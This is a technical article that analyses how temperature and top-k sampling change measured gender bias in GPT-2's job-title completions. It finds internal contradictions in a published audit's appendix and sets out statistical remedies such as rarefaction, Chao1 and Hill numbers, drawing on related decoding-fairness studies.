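For example, suppose that after the "man" prompt, "mechanic" has a probability of 0.08 and "security" has 0.10. After "security", the next token is "guard" with a probability of 0.80, "officer" with 0.10 or "consultant" with 0.10. "Security guard" therefore has a probability of 0.08, so the two jobs are equally common at T = 1. At T = 0.5, "guard" follows "security" 97% of the time, and security guards become about 1.5 times as common as mechanics. At T = 2, "guard" follows only 59% of the time, and there are about two security guards for every three mechanics. If temperature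 acted on whole titles, the two jobs would be equally common at every temperature.

The rule for odds ratios needs the same correction. The odds ratio between men and women for "security guard" versus "mechanic" follows the simple power rule if "guard" is equally likely after "The man works as a security" and "The woman works as a security", with the same alternatives, because the second step then cancels. If gender also affects the second word, the result can be larger or smaller than the rule predicts.

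Low temperatures also favour first tokens that can lead to many different titles. Karan and Du explain that the program sharpens the combined probability of everything that could follow a token, however that probability is divided. Suppose "sales" has a probability of 0.12 and leads equally often to "representative", "clerk" and "manager". Each of these titles then has a probability of 0.04, while "waiter", at 0.10, is 2.5 times as likely as any of them. Greedy decoding picks "sales" and so returns a less likely job. The single job it returns for each gender is therefore not always the most probable one under the model.

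High temperatures have the opposite effect and make longer job titles rarer. Near T = 100 with k = 50, a particular one-token job comes up about once in 50 completions. A two-token job needs two such draws in a row, which happens about once in 2,500 completions. "Security guard" would nearly disappear from the men's list for reasons unrelated to gender.

Top-k also applies to every token, so a title can be sampled only if each of its tokens is among the k most likely at its step. But each first token can lead to k different second tokens, so k = 10 allows up to 100 two-token titles. A job can also appear later in the sentence, as in "The woman works as a very good nurse". Kirk and colleagues could therefore find 30 different titles for women at k = 10.

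When a token matches a job title, the word may still be unfinished. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, point out that GPT models' tokens mark where a word begins but not where it ends. After "maid", the next token could be "en", which would make the word "maiden". The correct calculation includes the probability that the next token starts a new word, which many linguistic studies had left out.

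In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated how likely language models are to give each number when asked for a random one. This raised a similar problem, because "1" is also the beginning of "17", so Ansari multiplied the probability of each number by the probability that the model stops there. Ansari applied each temperature and truncation setting to the original logits, separately at every position. In a check on one small model, the most likely number had a calculated probability of 57.9% and made up 58.7% of the valid answers in 5,000 sampled responses. The same method could separate "assistant" from "assistant professor" and give the probability of any job that comes directly after the prompt, without sampling. It would miss jobs that come later, as in "very good nurse", because there are far too many possible sentences to list.

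## What happened when the settings were varied?

Kirk and colleagues varied k and T in the appendix to their audit, and the number of different jobs that GPT-2 returned ranged from 1 to 250. Women received fewer jobs than men at some settings and more at others, but the authors do not comment on this. Many of the published figures also contradict one another. The appendix is good evidence that the settings affect how many jobs appear, but it can't show whether they affect the difference between men and women.

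### One setting at a time

For each setting, Kirk and colleagues generated 1,000 completions of "The man works as a" and 1,000 of "The woman works as a", a seventh as many as they used for their main results on these prompts. They varied k (1, 10, 50, 100 and 500) with T at its default of 1, then varied T (0.1, 1, 10, 50 and 100) with k at its default of 50. Each set of five settings produced 10,000 completions.

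They extracted the job titles with the same software as before and report the top-five share, the 95% count and the number of unique titles. They do not report the Gini coefficient or the number of jobs that cover half or 90% of the titles, which are the measures used in the main text to support its claim that women's jobs are less varied. The unique titles and 95% counts are as follows.

| Setting | Unique titles, men | Unique titles, women | 95% count, men | 95% count, women |
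|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, T = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 10, T = 1 | 51 | 30 | 19 | 11 |
| k = 50, T = 1 (default) | 228 | 250 | 82 | 97 |
| k = 100, T = 1 | 123 | 126 | 78 | 82 |
| k = 500, T = 1 | 233 | 204 | 193 | 164 |
| k = 50, T = 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 50, T = 10 | 121 | 124 | 83 | 89 |
| k = 50, T = 50 | 121 | 128 | 85 | 94 |
| k = 50, T = 100 | 113 | 140 | 76 | 106 |

The authors conclude that a larger k produces more unique titles, as they expected, but less coherent text. They don't measure coherence or print any examples, though they note that OpenAI demonstrated GPT-2 with k at around 40. They also conclude that the default temperature of 1 produces more unique titles than lower or higher values.

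The appendix was a check on the number of jobs. It was not a search for the setting that gives the most varied jobs, since picking words at random from the whole vocabulary would do that. The paper never claims that the difference between men and women stays the same when the settings change, although a reader could easily assume so from seeing a robustness check in a paper on gender bias.

The appendix covers the difference in spread but names no jobs, so it doesn't show whether the jobs themselves differed. At k = 1, for example, a reader can't tell whether men and women got the same job.

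### Longer lists for women

The audit's main finding was that GPT-2 gives women a narrower range of jobs. By the number of unique titles, this holds at only two of the nine settings, k = 10 and k = 500. The lists are equally long at k = 1, and the women's list is longer at the other six settings. The 95% counts are similar. The men's count is higher at the same two settings, the women's is higher at five, and they are equal at the remaining two.

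Both the size and the direction of the difference change with the settings. At k = 10, the women's list has 41% fewer titles than the men's. At the default settings it has 10% more, and at T = 100 it has 24% more. An auditor who counted unique titles at k = 10 would have reported a strong bias towards fewer jobs for women, while one who counted them at T = 100 would have reported the opposite.

The default row is the most problematic for the paper because the main results come from those settings. It has more unique titles for women than for men (250 versus 228) and a higher 95% count (97 versus 82), which conflicts with the main finding. The top-five share still agrees with that finding, at 20.5% for women and 17.3% for men.

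Measures can disagree in this way without any error. In the main results, 43 jobs cover 90% of the women's titles and 66 cover 90% of the men's. If the appendix's default row described the same lists, covering the next five percentage points would take another 54 jobs for women but only 16 for men. GPT-2 would then give women a few very common jobs and many rare ones. The number of unique titles and the 95% count depend heavily on the rare jobs, but someone reading twenty completions would see several waitresses and nurses and hardly notice the rare jobs.

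Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. The three highest temperatures are nearly the same setting, so comparing them roughly shows how much the counts vary by chance. The women's list is longer by 3 titles at T = 10, 7 at T = 50 and 27 at T = 100. Chance probably accounts for much of that increase, and the 3-title difference at k = 100 could easily have been reversed.

The difference at k = 10 is larger, but it may have more to do with the wording of job titles than with the variety of jobs. At this setting, only ten tokens can come first after each prompt. The women's 95% count of 11 is close to ten, as it would be if most titles were single words straight after the prompt. The men's count of 19 must include titles that share a first word, or jobs that come later in the sentence. For example, "security guard" and "security officer" count as two jobs but use only one of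 the ten first tokens. If GPT-2 produces more two-word titles of this kind for men, their list will be longer at a small k even when both prompts allow the same number of first words.

### Do the numbers fit together?

Simple arithmetic on the paper's published numbers shows that much of the table can't be right as printed. The checks in this part are not from the paper itself.

The top-five shares have the clearest problem. The five most frequent of n different titles must make up at least 5/n of the total, the share they would have if every title were equally frequent. At k = 10, the men's list has 51 titles, so the top-five share must be at least 5/51, or 9.8%, but the table gives 5.6%.

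| Setting | Men, reported | Men, lowest possible | Women, reported | Women, lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, T = 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| k = 10, T = 1 | 5.6% | 9.8% | 4.3% | 16.7% |
| k = 50, T = 1 (default) | 17.3% | 2.2% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| k = 100, T = 1 | 0.8% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| k = 500, T = 1 | 0.9% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| k = 50, T = 0.1 | 86.8% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
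| k = 50, T = 10 | 1.1% | 4.1% | 0.9% | 4.0% |
| k = 50, T = 50 | 0.9% | 4.1% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| k = 50, T = 100 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 3.6% |

Fourteen of the 18 reported shares are impossible. The exceptions are the two at k = 1 and the two at the default settings. The 95% counts further widen some of the gaps between the reported shares and the lowest possible ones. At k = 10, 11 jobs make up 95% of the women's titles, so the top five must account for at least 43% of the total (five elevenths of 95%), but the reported share is a tenth of that.

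The two shares at T = 0.1 may have been calculated by dividing by completions instead of titles. The men's list there contains a single title, which must be 100% of the titles but could be 86.8% of the completions if the software recognised no job in the rest. The other 12 shares are too low for this explanation. For those, Kirk and colleagues may have added up five jobs that were not the most frequent ones. This is a guess, but in a list of 900 titles, five jobs that appear once or twice each make up about 1%, close to most of the impossible values.

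The appendix's shares for the default settings are possible, but they do not match the main results, which are for the same prompts, model and settings. The five most common jobs make up 41% of the women's titles and 24% of the men's in the main results, compared with 20.5% and 17.3% in the appendix. Even with only 1,000 completions, chance would rarely move a share of 41% by more than about three percentage points. "Waitress" and "nurse" alone make up 25% of the women's titles in the main results, more than the top five jobs together in the appendix. Women's jobs are more concentrated than men's in both sets of results, but the gap is 17 points in the main results and about 3 in the appendix.

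The default row also implies more job mentions than 1,000 completions are likely to contain. The men's list has 228 different titles, and 82 of them account for 95% of mentions. The other 146 each appear at least once and together make up the remaining 5%, so there must be at least 146/0.05, or 2,920, mentions in total. For women the minimum is 3,060. Each completion would have to name about three jobs in at most ten words. The same calculation gives a minimum of 900 or fewer for every other row, which 1,000 completions could supply. The default counts may come from a larger sample, perhaps the 7,000 completions per gender in the main audit, but then the top-five shares should match the main results.

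This row also contradicts the paper's claim that the number of unique titles rises with k. Between k = 50 and k = 100, the number falls from 228 to 123 for men and from 250 to 126 for women. At k = 100 the program can still draw every token it could draw at k = 50, and each is only slightly less likely. Suppose the 50 most likely tokens hold 80% of the probability and the 100 most likely hold 87%. Each of the original 50 would then lose about 8% of its chance of being drawn, which is far too little to halve the number of unique titles.

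The claim about temperature depends on the same row, because no other row has T = 1 and k = 50. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim about k. If the number of titles rises with k, the women's list should have fewer titles at the default settings than the 126 it has at k = 100. The number could not then peak at T = 1, because the women's list has 128 titles at T = 50 and 140 at T = 100. The 95% counts do not peak at T = 1 in any case, since the men's count is slightly higher at T = 10 and T = 50 than at the default, and the women's is highest at T = 100.

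A bar chart in the appendix repeats the 95% counts. Its labels match the table except for the default setting in the temperature half, where the chart shows 102 for men and 95 for women, while the table shows 82 and 97. This discrepancy changes which gender has the higher count.

The mismatch may come from two separate runs rather than a misprint. Each half of the test includes the default settings and comes to 10,000 completions, which implies that Kirk and colleagues ran the default twice. The table may repeat the first run while the chart shows the second. If so, the gender with more jobs changed between two runs at identical settings, and the men's count changed by 20, more than the gap between men and women in either run. Using the chart's values wouldn't restore the rise with k either, since 102 and 95 are still above the 78 and 82 at k = 100.

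### Versions and data

Kirk and colleagues posted three versions of the preprint, on 8 February, 6 August and 27 October 2021. The supplement to the first, titled *How True is GPT-2?*, doesn't have the test of k and T that appears in the later text between the download figures and the comparison with XLNet. The researchers seem to have added that test during the year.

The table is identical in the later preprint and the version published at NeurIPS, although other results differ. For XLNet, for example, the number of jobs that cover half of the titles is 11 for men and 5 for women in the preprint, and 9 and 6 in the published version. The authors evidently reworked other parts of the appendices. The preprint's record lists no revision after October 2021, and no one seems to have published a correction or a repeat of the test.

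The code and data promised in the record may be in intersectional_gpt2, a public repository on the software-sharing site GitHub. It belongs to OxAI, the Oxford student society whose members wrote the paper. If the repository includes the appendix's completions, a recount would show which of the contradictory numbers are right. If not, anyone could easily repeat the test, because the small GPT-2 is free to download and the completions are only ten words long.

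*Who Does What Job?* (Towards Data Science, 2023), a later article by one of the authors, compares how successive GPT models depict occupations, whereas the contradictions in the appendix concern a single model under different settings.

### Temperatures few people use

Even if the numbers were correct, the test would have a gap, because four of the five temperatures lie outside the range most people use. The temperature setting for OpenAI's model runs from 0 to 2, according to *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models can stand in for consumers in market research. That study went no higher than 1.8 because too many responses above that were degenerate. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), which used a model to estimate demand for Pampers nappies, also stopped at 1.8 and describes the responses beyond it as erratic and nonsensical.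 The limit may differ for GPT-2, but the appendix's three highest temperatures are 5, 25 and 50 times OpenAI's maximum.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), which discusses using models to imitate human research subjects, points out that top-k can limit the damage at high temperatures. But the 50 remaining tokens are still almost equally likely to be drawn at every step, even when only two or three make sense. A list of jobs sampled this way depends mainly on which job words are in the top 50, and hardly at all on the relative probabilities the model assigns them.

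The only tested temperature below 1 is 0.1, which is nearly the same as greedy decoding. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) cites a study by Bahamondes in which GPT-2's output started to become deterministic at about this temperature. A token that is 1.5 times as likely as the next most likely token at T = 1 becomes about 58 times as likely at T = 0.1. In the appendix, 1,000 completions at this temperature returned one distinct job for men and two for women.

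That leaves T = 1, which *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* describes as the default in most programming interfaces for language models. The paper also urges researchers to vary the temperature in their tests. Many users choose other values, and the example command that OpenAI published with GPT-2's code set T at 0.7 and k at 40. The appendix has no measurements near 0.7 or at a value such as 1.5.

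The missing range below 1 matters more, because the difference in spread can peak there, as it did in the example where "mechanic" was slightly ahead of "guard". A test with only T = 0.1 and T = 1 could miss such a peak and make it look as if the two lists just grow more alike as temperature falls.

The values of k are better chosen, since 10 and 100 lie on either side of the default and k = 50 is close to OpenAI's 40. But even k = 500 excludes 99% of GPT-2's vocabulary, and the authors did not try sampling without a limit. They also never changed temperature and k together, although OpenAI's example command changes both. A lower temperature and a smaller k can have opposite effects on the gap between men and women, so testing them separately can't show which effect is stronger when a user applies both.

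### Which results survive

The number of jobs still rises with k when the doubtful default row is left out. The men's list grows from 51 titles at k = 10 to 123 at k = 100 and 233 at k = 500, and the women's grows from 30 to 126 and 204. The unique titles and 95% counts in these rows are compatible with 1,000 completions, and the increases are far larger than the variation among the three highest temperatures. Greedy decoding and T = 0.1 have just as clear an effect, each leaving only one or two jobs. A count of the jobs GPT-2 gives women, such as 30 or 204, therefore means little without the sampling settings.

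A simple count of which settings give men or women more unique titles would judge the paper too harshly, because five of the six settings where women have more are weak evidence. Three are temperatures of 10 or above, where GPT-2's learned probabilities hardly affect the sampling. A fourth is T = 0.1, where the difference is a single title, and a fifth is the default row, whose numbers contradict each other. The comparisons at k = 10, 100 and 500 with T = 1 are more informative. Men have 21 more titles than women at k = 10 and 29 more at k = 500, while women have 3 more at k = 100.

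These three rows give some support to the paper's main finding but don't establish it. If the men's list were reliably longer, the difference should also appear at k = 100, which lies between the two settings where it is large. With one run per setting, we can't tell whether k = 100 is a chance exception or the difference really varies with k.

The main result at the default settings is based on separate evidence, with seven times as many completions, and mostly concerns common jobs such as waitress and nurse. The top-five share is the only measure in the appendix that focuses on common jobs, and its values are impossible at every other setting except k = 1, where they can't differ. Someone who runs GPT-2 at T = 0.7, or with k = 10, therefore can't learn from the appendix whether the jobs it gives women will be more or less concentrated than in the audit.

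## How much of the change comes from counting?

The number of different jobs on a list depends on how many titles researchers collect, as well as on the model's probabilities. Kirk and colleagues generated 1,000 completions per prompt at every setting but don't report how many contained a job title, so some of the changes in their appendix could come from differences in the number of titles collected. Completions without a job title may have reduced the counts at high temperatures, but they can't explain why the default settings produced about twice as many different jobs as k = 100.

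### More titles, more jobs

If a job has probability p, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding up the chances that each job appears at least once gives the expected number of unique titles:

expected unique titles = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) uses an equivalent formula for the number of species that a sample misses.

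A job with a probability of 0.1% has a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000 draws and a 99.9% chance in 7,000. A job with a probability of 5% is almost certain to appear in both samples, so the larger sample mostly adds rare jobs.

Mattern, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Stereotypes in Language Models*, object to measuring bias from sampled text because it requires too many samples to be practical. They cite a study that used 25 completions per prompt. A job with a 5% probability would be missing from 28% of such sets. The objection is much weaker against the main audit's 7,000 completions per prompt, at least for common jobs such as waitress and nurse. But a job with a 0.01% probability would still be missing about half the time.

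The size of the sample can change which gender has more different jobs. Suppose the "woman" prompt has 5 jobs with a probability of 8% each, 40 with 1% each and 400 with 0.05% each. The "man" prompt has 5 jobs with 5% each, 130 with 0.5% each and 100 with 0.1% each. These invented probabilities are the same in every column of the table, which gives approximate expected values.

| Measure | 100 titles | 1,000 titles | 7,000 titles |
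|---|---|---|---|
| Unique titles, women | 50 | 202 | 433 |
| Unique titles, men | 66 | 197 | 235 |
| 95% count, women | 45 | 152 | 263 |
| 95% count, men | 61 | 152 | 171 |
| Gini coefficient, women | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gini coefficient, men | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Top-five share, women | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Top-five share, men | 26% | 25% | 25% |

An auditor with 100 titles per prompt would find more distinct jobs for men than for women, but one with 7,000 would find almost twice as many for women as for men. The top-five share hardly changes with sample size because even a small sample contains the common jobs in roughly the right proportions.

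The Gini coefficient rises as the sample grows because new titles usually enter the list with only a few mentions, which makes the counts more unequal. If five jobs have 100 mentions each, the coefficient is 0. Adding ten titles with one mention each raises it to 0.65, although they account for 2% of all mentions.

Dropping rare titles, as Kirk and colleagues did for parts of their main analysis, therefore also affects the results. In the invented example with 7,000 titles, removing every job below 0.25% cuts the women's list from 433 titles to 45 and their Gini coefficient from 0.78 to about 0.42. The top-five share rises from 40% to 50% because the same five jobs are now part of a smaller total.

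### Completions without a job

Title loss reduces the number of job titles in the sample, even when the number of completions stays the same. In the invented example, if 10% of 1,000 completions contain no recognised job, 900 titles remain and the women's list has about 190 unique titles. If the loss is 60%, 400 titles remain and the list has about 117 unique titles, although the relative probabilities of the jobs have not changed.

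Title loss probably rises at high temperatures, where many sampled tokens don't begin a job title, but the appendix doesn't report it for any setting.

The appendix's other numbers limit how large the loss could have been. Titles outside the 95% count make up at most 5% of all mentions, and each appears at least once, so the total number of mentions is at least 20 times the number of these titles. For women at T = 100, there are 140 unique titles and the 95% count is 106, which gives a minimum of 20 × (140 − 106) = 680 mentions. Across the three highest temperatures, this minimum ranges from 680 to 760.

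If each completion named at most one job, no more than 32% of the completions at these temperatures lacked a job title. Some completions name two jobs, so the true share could be higher. At k = 100, the minimum is 900 mentions for men and 880 for women, close to what 1,000 completions would yield if 10.6% lacked a title, as in the main audit.

The share of completions that contain no job may also differ between men and women. Kirk and colleagues found it broadly balanced in their main data, but this may not hold at other sampling settings. If 20% of the men's completions and 30% of the women's contained no job, the men's list of jobs would tend to be longer even if both prompts had identical job probabilities.

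### What counts as one job

The number of unique job titles depends on the rules for merging them, because each variant counted separately adds one to the total, however rare it is. For example, Kirk and colleagues counted "assistant professor" separately from "professor", and "salesman" separately from "salesperson". Looser sampling settings let more of these variants appear, so part of an increase in unique titles could come from different names for much the same work.

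Counting "waiter" and "waitress" as separate jobs can have a similar effect. If the "woman" prompt returns only "waitress", counting them separately doesn't lengthen the women's list. At a high temperature, the prompt may return both words if both are among the 50 most likely tokens, and the same job is then counted twice.

A sentence that names two jobs adds two titles to the count, so a setting that produces more of these sentences gives a larger sample from the same number of completions. The two titles are also not independent draws, because GPT-2 may be more likely to produce "maid" after "waitress" than directly after the prompt.

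The ten-word limit removes jobs that come late in a sentence. This matters more at high temperatures, where words such as "very" often come before the job or replace it. It can also change a job title, for instance by cutting "assistant professor" to "assistant".

Any of these rules could affect the comparison between settings, even if it favours neither gender at the default settings, because the text became less coherent while the software and the rules stayed the same.

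### Why is the default row out of line?

Kirk and colleagues don't explain why the default row has so many more unique titles than k = 100, or why its top-five shares are far below those in the main results, so every explanation here is conjecture.

The row may come from a larger sample, as conjectured earlier. A sample seven times as large could easily contain twice as many unique titles, but it would not explain the top-five shares, which should barely change with sample size.

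The minimum numbers of mentions are strong evidence against the idea that the default row is correct and the other settings lost more titles. At k = 100, there were at least 880 mentions for each gender, so title loss can't have halved the number of unique titles. Title loss doesn't explain the results at high temperatures either. Removing a quarter of the titles at random removes at most a quarter of the unique titles on average, because some of the removed titles are repeats. If the default settings had produced about 900 titles and a high temperature 680, the women's 250 unique titles should have fallen to no fewer than about 189, but the table shows between 124 and 140.

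A third conjecture, that the denominator was different, does not fit all the figures. Dividing the women's top five by the titles for both genders would roughly halve their share, which matches the drop from 41% in the main results to 20.5%, but it would also turn the men's 24% into about 12%, not 17.3%. Dividing by completions instead of titles would reduce the shares by only about a tenth. No change of denominator would affect the number of unique titles.

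Two other explanations could account for both the long lists and the low shares. The default row may come from completions without the ten-word limit. Longer texts can mention several jobs, and the later ones might depend less on whether the prompt mentions a man or a woman. Or the row may include completions of other prompts, such as those with first names, for which the men's and women's lists were more alike. Including the prompts about ethnicity would not be enough to explain the low shares, because the women's top-five share was between 42% and 48% for all four ethnic groups, with mostly the same jobs at the top.

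The completions used for the row would settle the question, as would their number, their length and the count for each title. About 900 titles from short sentences would suggest a mistake in the calculation or the table. About 6,300 would suggest that the row came from the main sample, and several titles per sentence would suggest that no word limit was applied. If these data no longer exist, researchers could draw 1,000 completions per prompt at random from the main audit's data and count the unique titles again. A result near 120 would mean that the default settings give a count consistent with the one for k = 100.

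### Comparing samples fairly

The most direct remedy is to collect equal numbers of recognised titles instead of equal numbers of completions. A program can keep generating until every prompt has, say, 1,000 titles at every setting. For existing data, rarefaction does much the same. It draws random subsamples from the longer list, each the size of the shorter list, and averages the number of unique titles in them.

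Suppose one setting returns the ten women's titles from the first section's example, with nurse five times, waitress three times, and teacher and maid once each, while another returns only five recognised titles, which name three different jobs. The two settings are about equally varied, even though the first has four unique titles and the second has three, because the first list is twice as long. A random half of the first list would include "nurse" with a probability of 99.6%, "waitress" with 91.7%, and "teacher" and "maid" with 50% each, for an average of 2.9 unique titles.

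In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) applied the same idea to posts by AI agents on the social platform Moltbook. The study measured entropy, which is higher when a text uses a larger vocabulary more evenly. Raw entropy depends on the amount of text, so Kopteva drew the same number of words for each observation. The draws came only from the 200 most frequent words, which leaves out most of the rare words.

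Samples of the same size can differ in completeness. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared the variety of factual claims made by 27 language models. They point out that a given number of claims may capture nearly everything a repetitive model produces but miss much of what a varied one does. They therefore reduced their samples to equal coverage, which is the share of the total probability that belongs to types already seen. A simple estimate of coverage is 1 − f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once and n is the sample size. In the ten-title example, coverage is 80% for the women's list and only 40% for the men's, where six jobs appear once. Comparing the two lists at ten titles each therefore understates the difference between them.

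#### Estimating the missing jobs

Rarefaction discards data, whereas the Chao1 estimate uses the rare titles on a list to estimate how many jobs are missing from it. With f₂ as the number of titles that appear exactly twice, the formula is

Chao1 = unique titles + [(n − 1)/n] × f₁²/(2f₂)

The men's list of ten has eight different titles, six that appear once and two that appear twice. The estimate is 8 + 0.9 × 36/4, or about 16 jobs. No title on the women's list appears exactly twice, so the last part of the formula becomes f₁(f₁ − 1)/2, where f₁ is the number of titles that appear once, and the estimate is 4.9 jobs.

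With such short lists, these numbers are very uncertain. In the larger invented example, Chao1 estimates about 444 jobs for women and 226 for men from 1,000 titles each, close to the true totals of 445 and 235. It is less accurate on real lists, because their rare jobs differ more in probability. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which uses Chao1 to estimate missing composers and pieces in music collections, stresses that the result is a minimum.

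Such estimates can change a comparison between models. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. GPT-3.5 produced 868 different theorems that the researchers could verify, and GPT-4o produced 702. With a related method, they estimated totals of 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o, which reverses the order.

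Chao1 may overestimate the number of job titles in text generated at high temperatures, because each phrase that the software mistakes for a job can become a new title with one mention. Chiu and Chao corrected for similar errors in genetic data from viruses in pig faeces, where 8,025 of the 8,833 apparent types appeared only once. They estimated that the true number of types appearing once was about 2,831, which lowered the Chao1 estimate from 62,057 types to 10,261.

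#### The effective number of jobs

Hill numbers convert a list into an effective number of jobs, meaning the number of equally common jobs that would be just as varied. The formula has a parameter, q, that sets how much weight common jobs receive:

D = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

With q = 0, every job counts equally, and D is the number of unique titles. With q = 2, D is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, so common jobs count most. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is e raised to the power of the entropy.

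| Effective number of jobs (larger invented example) | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 445 | 235 |
| q = 1 | 79 | 132 |
| q = 2 | 28 | 63 |

Women have more possible jobs, but men's jobs are more varied when frequency is taken into account. Chiu and Chao advise that when the ranking changes with q, researchers should say only which list is more varied at a particular q. This would also be a reasonable way to describe the appendix's default row if its numbers were correct, since women have more unique titles there but also a higher top-five share.

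Hill numbers with a higher q depend less on sample size. At q = 2, a sample of 1,000 titles would give about 27 effective jobs for women and 59 for men, not far below the true values. Wright and colleagues chose q = 1 as a balance between rare and common claims. Small samples are a bigger problem at q = 1 because entropy estimates from them tend to be too low. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found this with ten answers per question from five language models. Correcting for unseen kinds of answer made the estimates more accurate.

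#### Intervals for the gap

Even with samples of equal size, the gap between men and women varies by chance. A bootstrap interval estimates the size of this variation. The program draws 1,000 completions at random from the 1,000 for men, putting each one back before drawing the next, and does the same for women. It then recalculates the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing whole completions instead of single titles keeps "waitress" and "maid" together when they come from the same completion.

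For the top-five share, the usual formula for the difference between two proportions gives nearly the same answer. The 17-point gap in the main results has an interval of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points. With 1,000 completions per prompt, the interval would be about 13 to 21 points, still far from zero. If the appendix's default row came from 1,000 completions, its gap of 3.2 points would have an interval of about −0.4 to 6.8. That interval includes zero, so we could not tell from the row whether women's jobs were more concentrated than men's.

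The interval should be for the gap itself because, as Chiu and Chao explain, two separate 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. The simple bootstrap also works poorly for counting unique titles. A title that appears in only one of 1,000 completions is missing from 37% of the new samples, and titles absent from the original completions can never appear, so the recalculated counts are systematically too low.

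## Do other studies find that sampling settings change measured bias?

Most studies that vary the sampling settings find that measured bias changes with them, but the size and direction of the change depend on the model and the measure. In GPT-2 and other models of its time, looser sampling (a higher temperature, or a larger k or p) usually brought the scores for men and women closer together, mainly because texts about women became more negative. In two newer models, lowering the temperature increases the share of story characters who are women. None of these studies counts job titles as Kirk and colleagues did, so their results can't be used to correct the numbers in that appendix.

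### Four ways of choosing tokens

Two years after their first test of GPT-2, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, compared four decoding methods on the small GPT-2, its predecessor GPT, and XLNet. The methods were greedy decoding, beam search, top-k with k = 40 and T = 0.7, and top-p with p = 0.95. To measure regard, they gave each model ten openings per group and drew 1,000 completions per group with top-k and another 1,000 with top-p. They reported no regard scores for greedy decoding or beam search, because these methods always return the same text for a given opening and would have produced only ten completions per group.

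| Negative regard | Men, top-k | Women, top-k | Gap | Men, top-p | Women, top-p | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 24% | 21% | 3 | 33% | 29% | 4 |
| GPT-2 | 31% | 21% | 10 | 36% | 30% | 6 |
| XLNet | 24% | 12% | 12 | 28% | 24% | 4 |

Top-p produced more negative text than top-k about both genders in all three models. In GPT-2 and XLNet the increase was larger for women, so the gap narrowed. If the completions are treated as independent, the change in XLNet is larger than chance would explain, but the change in GPT-2 could be chance. The top-k runs also used a lower temperature, so the comparison can't separate the effect of temperature from the effect of how unlikely tokens were cut off.

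On other measures in the same paper, looser sampling made the models look more biased. One of these compares the sentiment of texts whose prompts differ only in the country, occupation or name they mention. For GPT-2, the average distance between such texts was 0.19 with greedy decoding, 0.32 with top-k and 0.36 with top-p. But Sheng and colleagues generated only one completion per prompt for this measure. Two single texts usually differ somewhat in sentiment by chance, and more so when the model's output is more varied, so even a model with no preference between countries would get a worse score under looser sampling.

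In the texts used for this test, GPT-2's vocabulary grew from 880 words under greedy decoding to 3,443 under top-p, and the paper notes that none of its bias measures accounts for this variety. Job counts have the same weakness, since a longer list of titles can result from more varied text as well as from a change in how the model associates jobs with gender.

### Why the gap narrows

*An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tested ranges of sampling settings on the small GPT-2 and GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model based on GPT-3's architecture. The study tried ten values of k from 10 to 2,000, six temperatures from 0.4 to 0.9 and nine values of p from 0.1 to 0.9. At each setting, it drew 100 completions per opening and cut each one to a single sentence.

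As the temperature rose, the share of GPT-2's completions with negative regard increased from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men. The gap shrank from 11 percentage points to about 5 because the share increased more for women. Someone who judged fairness by the gap alone would therefore prefer the higher temperature, even though it produced more negative text about both groups.

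The temperature formula helps to explain this pattern. If writing a completion were a single choice between a negative text and any other kind, a higher temperature would move the share of negative texts towards 50% for both genders, and the share that started further from 50% would move more. Applied to the figures at T = 0.4, the formula predicts shares of 32% for women and 39% for men at T = 0.9. Both predictions are too high, because a real completion involves many choices among thousands of tokens. But the formula correctly predicts that both shares rise and that the women's share rises more, which narrows the gap.

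Text generated with looser settings also contains more negative words. Dhamala and colleagues checked the output against a list of 4,783 such words. As p went from 0.1 to 0.9, their share rose from 0.34% to 1.67% in texts about Christians. In texts about atheists, which were much more negative to begin with, it rose only from 2.26% to 2.63%.

Garbled text could also have confused the classifiers, but this seems to have had little effect. When the researchers randomly swapped a tenth of the words in 1,489 good sentences, the share with negative regard changed only from 23.9% to 23.7%. They also asked crowd workers to rate the quality of the completions and concluded that quality and negativity were not strongly related. That conclusion is doubtful for temperature, because three of the four correlations they reported were −0.84 or stronger, so settings with lower-quality text also tended to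 have more negative text.

### When the order of the groups changes

Changing the sampling settings can reverse which group is described more negatively. In GPT-2, texts about Christians were less negative than texts about Muslims at low values of p, but more negative above about p = 0.65. In GPT-Neo, the order for texts about Black and white people reversed at about k = 250. Men and women had nearly the same share of negative regard in GPT-Neo at p = 0.5, so a researcher who tested only that value would have found almost no gender gap.

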